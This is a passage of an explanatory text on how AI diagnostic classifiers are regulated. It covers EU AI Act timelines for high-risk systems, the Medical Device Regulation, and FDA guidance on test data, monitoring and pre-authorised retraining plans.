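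Diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device counts as high-risk, but a classifier for wildlife photographs normally does not. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027 and to a separate list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028 for medical devices and December 2027 for the listed uses. On either timetable, Article 15 does not yet apply to makers of diagnostic classifiers in December 2026. For suppliers of systems on the separate list, the date depends on the amended text.

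The EU's Medical Device Regulation already places similar duties on medical device makers. It requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended purpose, and manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many diagnostic programs before sale and publishes guidance that is not legally binding. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends test data that are independent of the development data, results for relevant patient subgroups, and a plan for monitoring performance in use. Separate guidance, finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can describe planned updates in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within the plan's limits without a new application each time. Retraining a fixed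 design on new images fits this arrangement fairly easily. A new search is harder to describe in advance because it might return a different network, so a manufacturer using an automated pipeline would have to specify which parts the search may change.
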